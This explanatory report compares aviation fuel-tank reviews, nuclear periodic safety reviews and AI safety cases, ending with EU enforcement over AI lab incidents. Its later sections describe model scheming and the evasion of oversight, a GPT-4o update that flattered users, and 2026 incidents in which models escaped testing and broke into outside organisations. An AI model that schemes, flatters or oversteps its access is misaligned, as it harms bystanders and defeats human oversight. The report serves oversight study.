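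The reviews found many more possible ignition sources across many aircraft models. Before the review results came in, the FAA had issued or proposed about 40 fuel tank airworthiness directives, which are binding safety orders, according to AviationPros' *No Fire in the Hole*. AINonline's *New fuel tank rules will make everyone safer* (2008) puts the total at about 100 by July 2008.

The reviews also missed a good deal. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) lists several examples. A mechanic left the cover off a vent hole on a Boeing 777, which then flew for more than 30 days with an opening between its centre tank and the wheel well, where hot brakes could have ignited the vapour. A 727's wing tank exploded on the ground in Bangalore in 2006. Early findings suggested that protective sleeves on its pump wires, fitted to improve safety, had worn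 out too soon. Even a pump designed to the strictest new requirements produced an ignition source during a certification test.

The FAA concluded that it was unlikely to find and remove every ignition source, so it added a second requirement. Its July 2008 rule limited how much of the time high-risk tanks could contain flammable vapour, unless the aircraft had another way to stop an ignition from becoming an explosion. One way to comply is inerting, which feeds nitrogen-enriched air into the tank. An industry committee had judged inerting too heavy and expensive in the late 1990s, when military systems kept oxygen at 9 per cent or less. FAA tests then showed that 12 per cent was low enough for airliners, which made a cheaper system possible. The rule affected about 2,700 existing Airbus and Boeing aircraft. The failures of the SFAR 88 reviews helped persuade the FAA that its whole strategy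 was inadequate, which may have been the reviews' most useful result.

All this took many years. The FAA proposed SFAR 88 in October 1999, more than three years after the accident, and published the final rule about 18 months later. Claims Journal (2005) reported that in July 2005 the NTSB's acting chairman complained that fuel tanks were as flammable as they had been in 1996. In June 2008 the FAA's *Incorporation of Fuel Tank System Instructions for Continued Airworthiness* (2008) was still advising airlines on how to add the new instructions to their maintenance programmes. A new FAA directive resulting from the manufacturer's fuel-system reviews took effect for a single MD-83 as late as April 2016. Airlines generally had until the end of 2017 to finish modifying older passenger aircraft under the flammability rule.

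Some of the delay was reasonable. Nobody had a practical inerting system for airliners in 1996, and the FAA expected the 2008 rule to prevent only one or two accidents in 35 years. Better wiring didn't need a similar breakthrough, and the FAA ordered it for older 747s in 1998 and older 737s in 1999, without waiting for the wider review.

### Nuclear reviews every ten years

SFAR 88 followed an accident and covered one system. Many nuclear regulators instead require a periodic safety review of the whole plant, usually every ten years, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) divides the review into 14 subjects, including the plant's design, the ageing of its equipment, the procedures its staff follow and lessons from other plants. The operator compares the plant with current standards on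 each subject. It then considers all the shortfalls together, since several small ones may combine into a serious one, and proposes improvements. The regulator decides whether the plant can keep running and on what conditions.

An old plant can rarely meet every modern standard, because some features, such as the basic layout of the building, are almost impossible to change. The operator therefore has to make the improvements that are reasonably practicable and justify the remaining gaps. In 2021 the French regulator set conditions for 32 of the country's oldest reactors to run beyond 40 years, using the safety goals of the newest French design as the reference. The original designs had no equipment for containing and cooling a molten core, so the operator had to add it to meet those goals.

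The United States does not require these reviews. The NRC relies on continuous inspection and can order changes at existing plants. It must normally show that a change would substantially improve safety and justify its cost, unless the change is needed for adequate protection or to meet existing requirements. This approach can deal with a known problem quickly, but it gives operators less reason to look for several modest weaknesses at once.

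A ten-year review schedule also works best alongside a way to start a review early when something unexpected happens. After a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, European governments began special "stress tests" of their nuclear plants within months, without waiting for the next scheduled reviews.

### Indicators that reopen a claim

A reviewer who returns to a plant after ten years has to work out why earlier engineers thought it was safe. A well-kept safety case records their reasons and can help the developer notice when one of them fails. Engineers link each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions it depends on, then give each assumption a measurable indicator with a limit set in advance. When an indicator crosses its limit, they reopen the claim and any others that rest on it. For the 747's fuel gauge, someone could have taken a few probes from old aircraft each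 year and measured the voltage at which they sparked.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. A company might claim, for example, that its cars notice pedestrians in time to stop in 99.99 per cent of encounters. If a car notices someone late and avoids hitting them only by luck, the encounter still counts against the claim. Crashes alone are too rare to give timely warning. American roads see roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven, so a fleet that covered 10 million miles a year would average about one death every eight years if it were only as safe as human drivers.

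Aviation researchers recommend something similar for machine learning. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes drift monitoring, in which engineers continuously compare a model's inputs and outputs in service with those from its training. The paper also finds that practical guidance for this stage is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) combines the indicators from UL 4600 with safety arguments that software can check for consistency. When a test result or incident contradicts part of the argument, the system identifies the affected claims so that people can decide what to do. The researchers demonstrate the idea on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The indicators cannot reveal the failure of an assumption that nobody wrote down, and the researchers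 stress that the original argument still has to be correct.

### Working through one claim about hacking

Developers cannot directly monitor the most important claim in a safety case. In the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Nobody can observe a system long enough to measure a probability that low, so the indicators have to cover the more modest claims that support the main one.

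Suppose a developer claims that its hosted model cannot take over a typical company's network without expert help. As evidence, the model failed all 50 attempts on a practice network, with the best agent software available and 50 million tokens per attempt. The developer could monitor the claim like this:

| Assumption | Indicator | Limit that reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has agent software much better than the testers' | 20 new attempts each month with the best public software | One success |
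| Users do not spend much more than the testers did | Tokens used on any one task that the developer's monitoring flags as hacking | 50 million |
| Further training has not made the model much more capable | Compute used for further training, as a share of the original | 10 per cent |
| The practice network is as hard to attack as real ones | Confirmed break-ins by the model without expert help | One |

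Three months after release, a new agent program comes out and one of that month's 20 attempts succeeds. The developer reopens the claim, along with the broader claim that the model's hacking risks are acceptable. It lowers the token limit for suspicious accounts while testers repeat the full evaluation with the new program. If the model succeeds in 6 of 50 attempts, the original claim is false, and the developer needs another argument, perhaps that its safeguards block such attacks. If the single success came from a mistake in setting up the practice network, the testers can fix the mistake and restore the claim with new evidence.

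The monthly test could easily have missed the new program. If the program gives the model a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt, 20 attempts will produce at least one success only 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 100 attempts, that rises to over 99 per cent. AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt in its hacking tests. At that price, the 80 extra attempts would cost about $800 a month, which is very little for a company that sells a frontier model.

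### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. Its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

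Six outsiders reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months with little contact with the company. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praised the case as unusually explicit and commended the company for publishing its tests. But they could not tell whether Google had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. This matters for keeping a case current, because if no decision depends on the argument, nobody has to act when part of it fails.

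The scope was also unclear. The case did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean one research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Google may have clarified these terms in unpublished documents.

The reviewers also wanted to know how long the case would remain valid. Google's model card assumed that if one model stayed below the alert threshold, so would any others developed before the next round of tests. But situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so Google has commercial reasons to improve these abilities, even though the case relies on their absence. Barrett and colleagues recommended that the case specify what behaviour would invalidate it. The developer would need this before setting limits for any indicators.

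The reviewers also challenged the theory with two accidents in which ordinary oversight failed without anyone trying to evade it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike is a much stronger one, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. It was an accident, but a scheming model with the same access might also need to get only one bad change past its overseers.

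### Restricting, repairing and withdrawing

When a product fails a review, someone has to restrict it, repair it, withdraw it or return it to an earlier version. An airworthiness directive identifies the affected aircraft and the danger, and sets out what owners must do and by when. Owners cannot legally fly an aircraft that does not comply.

A directive can restrict an aircraft quickly while engineers work on the repair. On 30 March 1998 the FAA received reports of three cases of arcing inside the fuel pumps of Lockheed L-1011 airliners. Four days later it ordered operators to carry enough fuel to keep the pumps submerged, so that an arc could not ignite the vapour. Other FAA directives have required new wiring or, for some 747-400s, added limits and repeated inspections to the maintenance programme. If no restriction is enough, authorities can ground the fleet, as they did with the 737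 MAX in March 2019.

AI developers have faster options for models they host, and much weaker ones for models that people can download.

| Response | Aircraft | Hosted AI model | Downloaded AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The authority limits how crews may fly it | The developer cuts token budgets, tools or access | The developer can change the licence for future versions but cannot supervise private computers |
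| Repair | Mechanics modify each aircraft by a deadline | The developer updates the model or its safeguards for everyone | The developer publishes a corrected version, which users can ignore |
| Withdraw | The authority grounds the fleet | The developer switches the model off | Websites delete the file, but existing copies still work |
| Return to an earlier version | Rarely practical | Often possible within a day or so | Each user decides |

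OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o when it withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users. Returning to an earlier version works well when the update caused the problem. It does not help if a new agent program has made the old version dangerous too, and it may bring back faults the update had fixed. Switching off a hosted model can also harm people who depend on it, such as patients in a hospital whose software uses its output.

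A developer cannot effectively recall a downloaded model. Aircraft are registered and easy to find, whereas anyone can copy a model file and run it in private. Before release, the developer therefore has to consider what people might do with the model for years afterwards, including fine-tuning it and connecting it to tools that do not exist yet. A later review cannot make the published model safe, but it can still warn potential victims and influence the decision on the next model.

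### The EU's first enforcement steps

The European Union has given its AI Office some powers like those of an aviation authority. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies in September 2026 to "get their house in order". Regnier said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that developers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

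So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It first used its new powers in August to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's incidents, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face, and a Claude model had reached the internet during Anthropic's tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient.

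Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the Commission to be ready to go further by evaluating models, fining companies and removing models from the market.

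On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The investigations could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported the Commission's response that it had only requested information and was assessing the answers.

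The AI Act may not cover these incidents. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute its scope. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models at the time. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

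The Commission has the better argument on safety grounds, whatever the courts decide about the law. Aircraft manufacturers need permission even for test flights, because a prototype can crash on people who have nothing to do with the test. Hugging Face was in much the same position as those bystanders. A recall would not have protected it, since OpenAI had not released the model. The AI Office would have needed to make OpenAI isolate and monitor the model properly during testing, and it is unclear whether the Act lets it do that.
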